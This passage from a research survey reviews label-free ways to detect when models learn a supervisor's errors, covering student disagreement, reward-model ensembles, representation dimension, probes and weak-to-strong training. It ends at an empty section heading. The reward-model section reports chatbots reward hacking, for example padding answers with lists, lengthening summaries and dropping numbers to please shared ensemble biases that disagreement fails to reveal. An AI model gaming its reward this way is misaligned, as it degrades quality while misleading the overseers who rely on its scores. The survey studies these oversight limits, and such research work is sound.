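Another approach compares students with each other on unlabelled inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate halves of a dataset and found that the two disagreed on new inputs about as often as each was wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same result when both networks had the same training data and differed only in their random initialization or the order of the examples. This table gives averages for networks trained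 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differed between the students | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting point | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting point only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The definitions allow these numbers to be far apart. Two students that are each wrong on a third of inputs could make identical mistakes and never disagree, or make mistakes on entirely different inputs and disagree on two thirds of all inputs.

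Jiang and colleagues attribute the match between disagreement and error to *calibration*. A large group of trained students is calibrated if, among the emails that exactly 80% of them call spam, 80% really are spam, and likewise for every other percentage. Two students picked at random disagree on such an email with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. A single random student is also wrong with probability 32%, because it has a 20% chance of missing each spam email (80% of the emails) and an 80% chance of misjudging each genuine one (the other 20%). If the group is calibrated at every percentage, average disagreement therefore equals average error. If calibration is imperfect, the two differ by at most the calibration error, a measure Jiang and colleagues define for this purpose.

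But nobody can check calibration without correct labels, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the argument circular because a developer who had the labels could measure the error directly. They also tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse on images where the networks disagreed more, and worse still on images from a different source. Their measurements support the method more than their theory does, since test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement could still rank checkpoints if its bias were constant across them.

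### What the supervisor's errors do to disagreement

All of that assumes correct training labels. To test the effect of incorrect ones, Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled CIFAR-10 as "animal" or "object" and gave 30% of the cats the label "object". A network that had fitted every training label then classified about 30% of new cats as objects, even though the labels never identified which animals were cats. Its answers on other animals hardly changed. A network whose training was stopped early did not reproduce the error.

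The students' answers are calibrated to the supervisor's labels, so disagreement between students estimates how often a student will differ from the supervisor, but is little evidence of how often the student is wrong. To see how much these two rates can differ, suppose that each fully trained student, taught on its own set of images, independently calls any given cat an object as often as the supervisor does. Nakkiran and Bansal have some preliminary evidence that this is roughly true for individual images.

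| Cats the supervisor calls objects | Student's true error on cats | Disagreement between two students | Majority answer of many students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | Animal |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | Animal |
| 30% | 30% | 42% | Animal |
| 70% | 70% | 42% | Object |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | Object |

A 42% disagreement rate between students is equally consistent with a true error rate of 30% and one of 70%. If the supervisor mislabels every cat, the students agree perfectly on cats and are always wrong about them. The majority vote also depends on class-preserving noise, because it removes the supervisor's errors when they affect fewer than half of the cats and extends them to every cat when they affect more than half.

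The same calculation suggests that disagreement between two students might show when to stop training early. When both have learned the task but not the errors, they call nearly every cat an animal, so they rarely disagree. As each memorizes a different set of mislabelled cats, their disagreement on new cats should climb towards 42%. In a related experiment with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, Nakkiran and Bansal found that a network reproduced more of the supervisor's confusions as training went on, to a similar extent on training and test images. Label Wave detects a similar instability by comparing a student with itself one epoch earlier, which takes less compute than training a second student. Neither Nakkiran and Bansal nor Jiang and colleagues tested disagreement as a stopping rule, and it would not reveal a mistake that both students learn.

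### Groups of reward models

The most thorough tests of that last problem come from research on reward models. A reward model learns from human raters and then supervises the training of a chatbot. If it overrates some kind of response, the chatbot learns to produce that kind, and the score rises while the quality falls, which is called *reward hacking*. An obvious defence is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose combined score is less likely to depend on one member's mistake.

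In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) report that Coste and colleagues (2023) found ensembles effective with synthetic preference labels. Eisenstein and colleagues ran their own experiments with human preferences, and the results were less encouraging. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then turned each into a reward model five times, with a different seed each time, so that they could compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not.

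The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out human preferences, but when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues had the language model write several candidate summaries and used the reward models to choose one. A larger reward model rated the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when an ensemble with separate pretraining did.

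Disagreement among the reward models, a signal that requires no labels, also grew as a chatbot trained and its responses drifted away from those used to train the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues repeatedly used the reward models to rank the chatbot's latest responses, and the rankings became less alike, particularly when the researchers let the chatbot move far from its starting point. Disagreement grew less among reward models with shared pretraining, which tended to overrate the same responses.

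Some failures produced no disagreement because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's responses were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was instead for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer possible errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data, but can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses are very different from it.

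The choice of judge also mattered. The larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences, they detected more cases in which further training made the responses worse. A held-out score from a judge trained by the same supervisor can therefore miss errors that a less closely related judge would reveal.

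A calculation shows why more members would not help. Suppose each reward model's score has an error of 0.3 that all members share, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.6. The mean squared error is 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 for one model and 0.09 + 0.36/5 = 0.16 for the average of five, and it can never go below 0.09. Members disagree only because of their independent errors, so if the shared error doubled during training, they would disagree no more than before. Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the chatbot trained on it converges to the one that is best according to the biased average.

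Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions in which all members share one network and differ only in a final layer, versions in which each member adds a small set of trained parameters to a common model, and versions that average the parameters of several reward models into one. It cites a comparison in which the added parameters protected better against reward hacking than separate final layers did. However, sharing a network removes the separate pretraining that gave Eisenstein and colleagues their most diverse ensembles.

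### Using consensus to choose labels

Agreement between supervisors, rather than students, can help decide which labels to train on. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score each step in a chain of reasoning about biology, such as whether switching off one gene affects another. Expert labels for single steps were too expensive, so a language model judged every step under three different prompts, and three smaller models tried to complete the reasoning from that step. In the completion test, a step counted as correct if at least about half of the attempts reached the right answer. The majority verdict became the training label.

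Chan and colleagues then computed two measures of reliability. *Self-consensus* is 1 minus the variance of a step's verdicts, so it is highest when the verdicts are unanimous. *Neighbourhood consensus* is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps. Splitting each measure into high and low gives four groups of labels.

They tested the resulting model by having it choose the best of eight answers. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100% that penalizes both missed effects and false alarms.

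- **Several sources of labels or one:** average F1 was 68.5% with majority labels and 66.9% with labels from a single prompt.
- **Only the most reliable labels:** on a type of cell absent from training, the group with high consensus on both measures contained about 62% of the labels and gave an F1 of about 64%, nearly the same as all of them. Groups with low self-consensus did much worse on their own.
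- **Fewer examples:** 100,000 chains of reasoning, chosen to balance the four groups, gave about 64.5% on the same cells, against 64.0% for the full 351,000.

Consensus therefore identified many of the labels that could be left out. But adding steps with low self-consensus and high neighbourhood consensus to the most reliable group further improved results on the new cells. Disagreement can mean that a step is hard, and hard steps may be worth learning from.

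These results don't show that consensus can replace ground truth. The judge saw the correct final answer to each question, and completions counted as successes only if they reached it, so every label used ground truth. The judge, the completing models and the student also all belonged to the Qwen3 family, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Neighbourhood consensus offers little protection against those because it measures only how much the verdicts on similar steps agreed. If every labeller misjudged a whole region of steps in the same way, those steps would get the highest score on both measures.

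Chan and colleagues prove a limit on the student's true error, but they assume that the reliability weight they derive from consensus equals the probability that the majority label is correct. This again assumes calibration, and checking it would require correct labels for a sample of the steps.

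## Changes in the network's internal representations

A network computes its output in stages, and the intermediate stages can change in ways that don't show in the output. Each layer turns an input, such as an email or a photograph, into a list of numbers called the layer's *representation* of that input. If a layer produces 512 numbers, each input becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. The last layer computes a score for each class from that point's position.

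A developer can describe this cloud of points at every checkpoint without any labels. Its *intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent directions in which points vary around a typical point. Its *effective rank* reflects how evenly the whole cloud's variation is spread across directions. A similarity measure can also compare the clouds from two checkpoints, or two students, by testing whether inputs that are neighbours in one cloud are also neighbours in the other.

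### Dimension from the distances between neighbours

If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle encloses about four times as many of them. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a sphere encloses eight times as many. The rate of growth therefore reveals the dimension, even when the sheet lies in a space with 512 dimensions. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, used this idea to find the point at which a student starts to fit wrong labels. They estimate the *local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) at an input *x* from its *k* nearest neighbours:

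LID(*x*) = −1 / [(1/*k*) × Σ ln(*r*ᵢ / *r*ₘₐₓ)]

Here *r*ᵢ is the distance to the *i*-th nearest neighbour and *r*ₘₐₓ is the distance to the farthest of the *k*. If the four nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, the logarithms average −0.29 and the estimate is 3.5. If they lie at 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the estimate is 10.5. Neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface.

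Ma and colleagues measured local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) in the second-to-last layer, using 20 neighbours within random batches of 128 inputs and averaging over ten batches. This added only 1–2% to the training time. When they trained convolutional networks on correct labels, LID fell and then levelled off as test accuracy reached its maximum. With 40% symmetric label noise, LID fell and then rose, while test accuracy did the opposite. They found this pattern on four image datasets.

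Ma and colleagues explain the rise in dimension by how the representations of mislabelled examples move during training. If a photograph of a bird is labelled "airplane", its representation at first lies among those of other birds. As the student fits the label, the representation moves towards the airplanes, where it is an outlier, and accommodating it requires extra dimensions in the space around it. This account suggests a weakness that they did not test. If the supervisor labelled a whole group of similar birds "airplane", their representations would move together and remain neighbours, so the dimension might not rise at all.

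### A stopping rule based on dimension

The rule compares each epoch's LID with the LID values from a window of preceding epochs. If the new value is more than two standard deviations above their mean, the rule marks a turning point and restores the model from the previous epoch.

The turning point can come well after LID reaches its minimum. Suppose LID falls by one unit per epoch and then rises at the same rate. With a window of ten epochs, the earlier fall inflates both the mean and the standard deviation, so the rule doesn't fire until six epochs after the minimum. Going back one epoch still leaves the student five epochs past the minimum.

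Ma and colleagues continue training past the turning point, but replace each label with a blend of the supervisor's label and the student's own answer. The supervisor's label has the weight exp(−(*i*/*T*) × LIDᵢ/LIDₘᵢₙ) at epoch *i* of *T*, where LIDₘᵢₙ is the lowest value in earlier epochs. By the last epoch, this weight would fall to 37% even if LID stayed at its minimum, and to 30% if LID were 20% above it. The LID measurement therefore mostly determines when the blending starts, and the weight after that depends mostly on the epoch number.

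The table shows some of the resulting accuracies. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Training labels | Ordinary training | Best of four rival methods | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 40% wrong | 68.5% | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| SVHN, 40% wrong | 62.9% | 79.1% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | 73.5% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, none wrong | 89.3% | 90.3% | 89.4% |

These were strong results in 2018. Liu and colleagues' method has since done better on CIFAR-10 at the same error rate, though in a different setup. It is also hard to judge the stopping time from the table, because the results depend on both the timing and the new labels. Ma and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a student that stopped at the turning point without the new labels. They tested only symmetric label noise and left other kinds of label error to future research.

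### Dimension in language models

*Less is More* (2025) tracks a similar quantity while language models train. It estimates the dimension from the ratio of the distances between each token, a word or part of a word, and its two nearest neighbours. In two dimensions, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first about a quarter of the time, but in ten dimensions this happens about one time in a thousand. The method makes an estimate within each neighbourhood of 64 or 128 tokens, then averages over thousands of neighbourhoods.

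In the test closest to early stopping, BERT was fine-tuned to recognize seven emotions in dialogue. The mean dimension fell from 9.9 to about 7.3 in the first epoch, then rose to about 8 by the end of training. The loss on held-out data also rose strongly after the first epoch, so the minimum in dimension seemed to mark the start of overfitting. But the F1 score that weights emotions by how common they are declined only after the second epoch, and the F1 score that counts all emotions equally improved until about the third. Stopping at the minimum would have avoided the rise in loss but missed later gains in accuracy on the rarer emotions.

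In a second test, the dimension was a better guide to accuracy than the validation loss. A model learned to keep track of what a user had asked for during a conversation. Its validation loss reached a minimum after about 7,500 batches, but its accuracy kept improving until about 25,000. The dimension also kept falling until that point, even when measured on the training data alone.

A third test examined grokking in modular addition. The dimension first rose for several thousand steps. In the runs that later generalized, it dropped as validation accuracy began to improve. In runs trained on only 10% or 15% of the possible problems, the dimension stayed high and the networks did not generalize. A rule that stopped training at the first rise would have ended the successful runs before they generalized.

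None of these experiments added wrong labels, so they test whether dimension tracks overfitting and generalization, not whether it detects a supervisor's mistakes. *Less is More* also found that fine-tuning on one collection of dialogues substantially lowered the dimension on new dialogues of the same kind, but hardly changed it on Wikipedia or Reddit text. A fall in dimension therefore seems to show that a model has specialized in a kind of data. Learning a supervisor's consistent mistake could be part of that specialization.

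### Effective rank

To compute effective rank, the developer finds the independent directions in which the cloud varies and the share *p* of the total variance along each. The effective rank is exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*). Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give 1.8.

*FinRegimeBench* (2026) tested effective rank as a stopping signal for five networks trained on financial market data without labels. All five became worse at separating market regimes, such as calm and turbulent periods, without a matching fall in effective rank. A rule that stopped when the rank dropped below 99% of its previous peak did not consistently improve on using the network from the last epoch. The rank was useful only for excluding networks whose representations had collapsed into a few directions. This experiment had no label errors to detect, but it shows that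 a representation can become less useful while its effective rank barely changes.

In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) had more success by applying effective rank to gradients. For each training example, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's parameters. This gradient combines the example's representation with the difference between the student's probabilities and the supervisor's label, so computing it requires no correct labels. Randomly mislabelled examples push the last layer in many different directions, so the rank should rise while the student is fitting them and fall afterwards.

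They observed this rise and fall in several networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the peak rank was about 29 with correct labels, 63 with 20% of the labels wrong and 97 with 60% wrong. They also calculated how much removing each example would lower the rank. With half of the labels wrong, 95% of the 100 most influential examples were mislabelled. Correctly labelled examples with high losses had almost no influence, so the measure does not simply pick out difficult examples. On the human "Worst" labels, about 40% of which were wrong, 94% of the 100 most influential examples were mislabelled.

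The timing of the rise is less settled. Bathula and Joshi define its start as the epoch when the rank has made 20% of its total increase, which they can calculate only after the run ends. With human labels, the rise started 29 epochs before test accuracy met their criterion for a decline, with a standard deviation of 13 epochs between runs. A developer who stopped training at the start of the rise might lose useful training, and the lead time varies too much for waiting a fixed number of epochs to solve the problem. In a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, the lead time depended more on the choice of thresholds. Bathula and Joshi do not present the measure as a validated stopping rule.

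They also did not test class-dependent errors. Baygorrea and Gomes tested them with a related measure of the student's output probabilities, which is zero when the student is completely unsure or completely certain and highest in between. When wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes, stopping at the peak of this measure worked about as well as established rules at error rates up to 40%, but much worse at 60% and above. With class-dependent errors (pair noise), the peak came within the first two epochs, and the rule did worse than the established ones.

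### Similar hidden layers, different outputs

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compare representations using *information imbalance*. For each input, they find the nearest neighbour in the first representation and that neighbour's distance rank in the second. They average these ranks and scale the result so that it is near 0 if the first representation predicts the second and near 1 if the two are unrelated. With 2,000 inputs, an average rank of 10 gives an imbalance of 0.01.

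They applied it to pairs of networks trained on the same labels from different random starting points. In very large networks, the hidden layers of the two became almost equivalent regardless of the share of wrong labels. The class scores became equivalent only when the labels were correct, and otherwise the imbalance rose with the error rate. Moderate label noise also had little effect on how informative the hidden layers were, and most of the damage was in the last layer.

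A developer could apply the same measure to successive checkpoints, but Umar and colleagues compared networks of different sizes rather than different stages of training. If their result also holds during training, a similarity measure on a large network's hidden layers could stay steady while the network's answers got worse.

### Recovering the rule from a network that gives wrong answers

Liu and Lu, whose networks fitted wrong labels first in modular addition, give an extreme example of this separation. Each neuron in their two-layer network has three lists of 113 weights, one for each of the two input numbers and one for the answer, with one weight per possible value. Earlier researchers had found an exact solution for neurons that square their input, in which all three lists are waves that complete the same whole number of cycles over the 113 values.

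Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces a term that depends only on the sum of the two numbers. Each wave repeats a whole number of times over 113 steps, so the sums 150 and 37 fall at the same point on the wave, as the task requires. The third wave links that point to the possible answers. When the network adds up neurons with many frequencies, their waves reinforce one another only at the correct answer.

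Liu and Lu trained networks with a more common type of neuron, which has no known exact solution, and guessed that these had learned something similar. Their filter changes each neuron after training:

1. Write the neuron's answer weights as a sum of waves, using a Fourier transform.
2. Find the frequency with the largest amplitude.
3. Keep that frequency in all three lists and remove every other one.

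When 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered networks still reached near-perfect accuracy on new problems. The discarded frequencies had mostly fit the wrong labels. The networks had learned the rule, but the weights that memorized the errors had obscured it. In a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the last layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

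The filter depends on knowing that the network uses waves to solve modular addition. Liu and Lu also tried a more general method that ranks neurons by their largest possible effect on the output and removes the weaker ones. It helped much less than the filter, and it used correctly labelled validation examples to decide how many neurons to keep.

### Reading the answer with a probe

For ordinary tasks, researchers usually look for hidden information with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a layer's representations without changing the network. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train probes on the final layer of language models for a set of text tasks.

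| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original model, with correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on the weak supervisor's labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Both probes used correct labels, so the six-point difference comes from fine-tuning on the flawed labels, which made the true answers easier to read from the representation. The second probe was noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned model's own answers. Burns and colleagues compare this with the finding by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) that a model trained on biased labels can give very biased answers while still representing the intended concept well.

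Some probes work without correct labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on partly random labels until most had fitted nearly all of them. They then used the same flawed labels to find the main directions of variation for each class in a hidden layer, and assigned each new image to the class whose directions it matched best. With one exception, this method was more accurate than the network for at least one layer. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was up to 2.2 times as accurate, and up to 3.3 times when correct labels were used to find the directions. The flawed labels probably sufficed because random errors spread across all classes, so correct examples can remain the largest group under each label even when most labels are wrong.

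Ketha and Ramaswamy tracked the same probe during training in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026). In most networks, the probe's accuracy rose and peaked together with the network's own accuracy, then usually fell less and levelled off higher. They improved many of the networks without further training by building a linear probe into the last layer's weights. But a probe's accuracy does not always reflect what the network has learned. When many of the labels were wrong, probes on the first layers of an untrained ResNet-18 were more accurate than the trained network at its best checkpoint.

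A new last layer can sometimes recover part of the accuracy lost by training for too long, so the damage may be less permanent than it appears from the student's answers. For the same reason, measuring the hidden layers cannot establish that the answers are still good. To recover the right answers, Liu and Lu used the structure of the task, and Burns and colleagues used ground truth. Ketha and Ramaswamy needed neither because the label errors in their experiments were random. If the supervisor's errors are predictable, a probe trained on its labels can learn those errors too. Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on the weak supervisor's labels were less accurate than probes trained on correct labels.

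## Language models trained on a weaker model's labels

Most of the evidence so far on when to stop training comes from image classifiers, many of them trained on labels with random errors. Burns and colleagues instead trained a language model on labels from a much weaker model. The stronger model had already learned a good deal about the task. They wanted to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people.

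### The design

Burns and colleagues split a dataset in half. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the correct labels for one half, then had it label the other half. They trained a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels and called its accuracy the *strong ceiling*. The models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

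One of their side experiments, on ImageNet photographs, shows how PGR works. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which was 56.6% accurate. A student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. Its PGR is therefore (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or about 42%. A weaker student reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct labels, so its PGR was about 58%. A less accurate student can have a higher PGR because PGR compares each student with the accuracy it would reach if trained on correct labels.

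The main experiments covered three kinds of task.

| Task | What the student has to answer | PGR after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and other topics | Over 20% even for very wide gaps, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best move in a position | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size |
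| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot responses a person preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. In chess, however, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR can't reveal this harm because it measures progress from the supervisor's accuracy, not from the student's accuracy before fine-tuning.

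### Decline within a single epoch

The reward models trained for one epoch, so they never saw the same comparison twice. When the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor, its clean accuracy typically rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the epoch ended. Repeated examples cannot have caused this decline, so the student was apparently imitating the supervisor's errors rather than memorizing individual labels.

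Oracle stopping shows how much perfect timing would improve results. In reward modelling, it raised PGR by about 5 points over the end of training. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points over the end of training and by 10 points over stopping on held-out labels from the supervisor. Stopping on the supervisor's labels therefore captured only about a third of the possible gain. If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the strong ceiling is 80%, a 15-point gain in PGR equals 3 points of accuracy. Burns and colleagues note that their oracle figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck.

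Held-out agreement did much better in Toner and Storkey's experiments, but most of their label errors were random to some degree. Here the weaker model makes the same kinds of mistake on the held-out examples as on the training examples, so a model that copies those mistakes can get a higher agreement score.

In reward modelling, PGR was still low with oracle stopping, so timing was also not the main obstacle there. Burns and colleagues got a larger improvement, roughly 10 to 20 points, by first fine-tuning the student on the conversation text without preference labels. Together with oracle stopping, this brought PGR to 30–40%.

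### How many mistakes the student copies

After ordinary training, the student's agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. That can happen only if the student copies some mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 inputs and the student agrees with it on 80. At most 70 of those agreements can be on correct answers, so at least 10 must be on mistakes, which is a third of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. A developer could do this calculation without labelling individual inputs, but would need to know the supervisor's accuracy.

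Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit them. Agreement with the supervisor also fell as students got larger in chess and reward modelling, where Burns and colleagues did not use early stopping, so early stopping can't explain the trend. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when fine-tuning data are limited.

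The decline during training was worst for wide gaps, even though larger students copy fewer mistakes. A student that is barely stronger than its supervisor probably shares many of its mistakes from the start, so it has little accuracy to lose. For example, a small student might go from sharing 60% of the supervisor's mistakes to sharing 65%, while a large one goes from 20% to 40%. The large student loses more accuracy but still shares fewer mistakes at the end.

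This explanation assumes that the student brings useful knowledge from pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested that assumption on hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to outperform their supervisors, and the ability to do so emerged as pretraining progressed.

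Future student models may copy human mistakes more readily than today's large models copy a small model's mistakes. Little in a large model's training teaches it the particular errors of a small one, but training on huge amounts of human writing is likely to make future models very good at predicting what people will say. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the main reasons their results could be too optimistic.

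### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues' best method for the language tasks changes the loss function so that the student can keep answers that contradict its supervisor:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(*f*, *w*) + α × CE(*f*, *h*)

CE is the cross-entropy, *f* is the student's probability for "yes", and *w* is the supervisor's. The student's answer with the uncertainty removed is *h*, which is 1 if *f* is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training with this formula is equivalent to training the student on a blended label, (1 − α) × *w* + α × *h*.

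Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20% and the student gives it 70%, which is above the threshold. Ordinary training would lower the student's probability towards 20%. With α = 0.5, the blended label is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 60%, so the student becomes a little less confident but keeps its answer. With α = 0.75, the blended label is 80%, so training raises the student's probability, moving it further from the supervisor's.

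The threshold is set so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as "yes". The datasets are balanced, so this prevents the student from reinforcing a tendency to give the same answer every time. The weight α starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

This schedule partly serves as a stopping rule. Once α is above 0.5, the blended label favours the student's current answer, whatever the supervisor's label is. The largest students reach that point after about 13% of training. The developer still has to decide when training should stop favouring the supervisor's labels, but does so in advance.

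With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made the choice of stopping point less important. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, oracle stopping beat stopping on the supervisor's labels by 15 points of PGR under ordinary training, but by only about 5 points with the confidence loss. In a few cases, the student matched the ground truth more often than it matched the labels it had trained on. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

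Burns and colleagues checked their methods against ground-truth labels many times during development. But they adjusted the settings only on smaller models and eight of the language datasets, and kept GPT-4 and the other datasets for later testing. The large gain is therefore unlikely to come only from tuning on the test tasks.

Several other remedies gave no significant improvement, including dropout, stronger penalties on large weights, averaging the student's weights over training, and a loss function designed for noisy labels. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were.

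### Replications with open models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B and the student was Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit from the confidence loss at similar model sizes.

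EleutherAI used held-out labels from the supervisor to decide when to stop training, so choosing a checkpoint required no ground truth. They also tried removing the 10% of training labels that most strongly contradicted a simple probe of the student's hidden layers, and training a new student on the first student's answers, but neither method consistently helped.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replace some of the supervisor's labels with the student's own answers. They train the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 80%, they use the student's answer as the training label. Otherwise, they keep the supervisor's label, shifted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table gives the PGR of a student with 14 billion parameters.

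| Supervisor and task | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, science questions | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2, yes-or-no reading questions | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2, everyday reasoning | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B, science questions | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen-1.8B, yes-or-no reading questions | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B, everyday reasoning | 21% | 21% | 45% |

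On the reading questions with GPT-2 as supervisor, the confidence loss made the student less accurate than the supervisor, presumably because the student's early answers were poor and the loss reinforced them. Lang and colleagues' method avoided this, but it needs correct labels from another dataset to train the student to identify questions it can answer. Training always lasted two epochs, and the other settings were the same for every task, so the experiments did not test a stopping rule.

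### Filtering the supervisor's answers in mathematics

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained students on a weaker model's worked solutions to mathematical problems. They sampled ten solutions to each problem from the supervisor, took the most common final answer, and used the share of solutions that reached it as the supervisor's confidence. They discarded problems below a chosen confidence threshold and trained the student on the rest. In a second stage, the trained student answered the discarded problems, and they added its most confident answers to the training set for a fresh copy of the student.

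With Llama 3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the supervisor was 74.8% accurate and the strong ceiling was 80.4%. The student reached 75.2% with ordinary training, 80.3% with filtering and 81.5% after the second stage, which correspond to PGRs of 7%, 99% and 121%. The PGR differences are large partly because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only 5.6 points, so each point of accuracy counts for 18 points of PGR.

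The best threshold varied greatly between models. These are the PGRs after the first stage on MATH, a harder set of problems.

| Student | No filter | 30% threshold | 70% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 36% | 36% | 113% | 94% |
| DeepSeek 67B | 66% | 120% | 61% | 7% |

A developer who applied Llama's best threshold to DeepSeek would have done slightly worse than with no filter. Strict filters remove hard problems as well as wrong answers. The average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale as the threshold rose.

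For their main results, Shi and colleagues used the thresholds that gave the highest test accuracy, which can't be identified without ground truth. They acknowledge that choosing a threshold automatically is an unsolved problem. Picking the best of many results also exaggerates the gain. DeepSeek's best two-stage PGR on MATH was 127% on 500 test problems but 107% on a set about ten times larger. All the students trained for two epochs, so the experiments show that wrong answers do harm but not when in training the harm begins.

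### How much the student knew already

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, also filter labels, but use the supervisor's last hidden layer to do it. They train a small network to predict from this layer whether the supervisor's answer is correct, then keep the labels with the highest scores. The network learns from correctly labelled questions in one dataset and then scores answers in others. It worked well on new datasets with the same format, such as multiple choice, but less well when the format changed.

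Their figures also show a weakness of PGR. The table gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks, with Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor and Qwen3-14B as the student. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

| | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52.6% | 0% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 78% |
| Student trained on unfiltered labels | 86.0% | 97% |
| Student trained on filtered labels | 87.1% | 100% |
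| Student trained on ground truth | 87.0% | 100% |

The student had a PGR of 78% before training on any labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues account for this by measuring progress from the untrained student, which lowers the PGR for unfiltered labels from 97% to 87%. In another pair of models, from the OLMo2 family, unfiltered labels raised the student's accuracy only from 73.8% to 74.7%, while filtered labels raised it to 80.9%. When the supervisor is very weak, the untrained student may be one of the best checkpoints, so a stopping rule for models like these should include the option of not training on the supervisor's labels at all.

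### Automated research on the same problem

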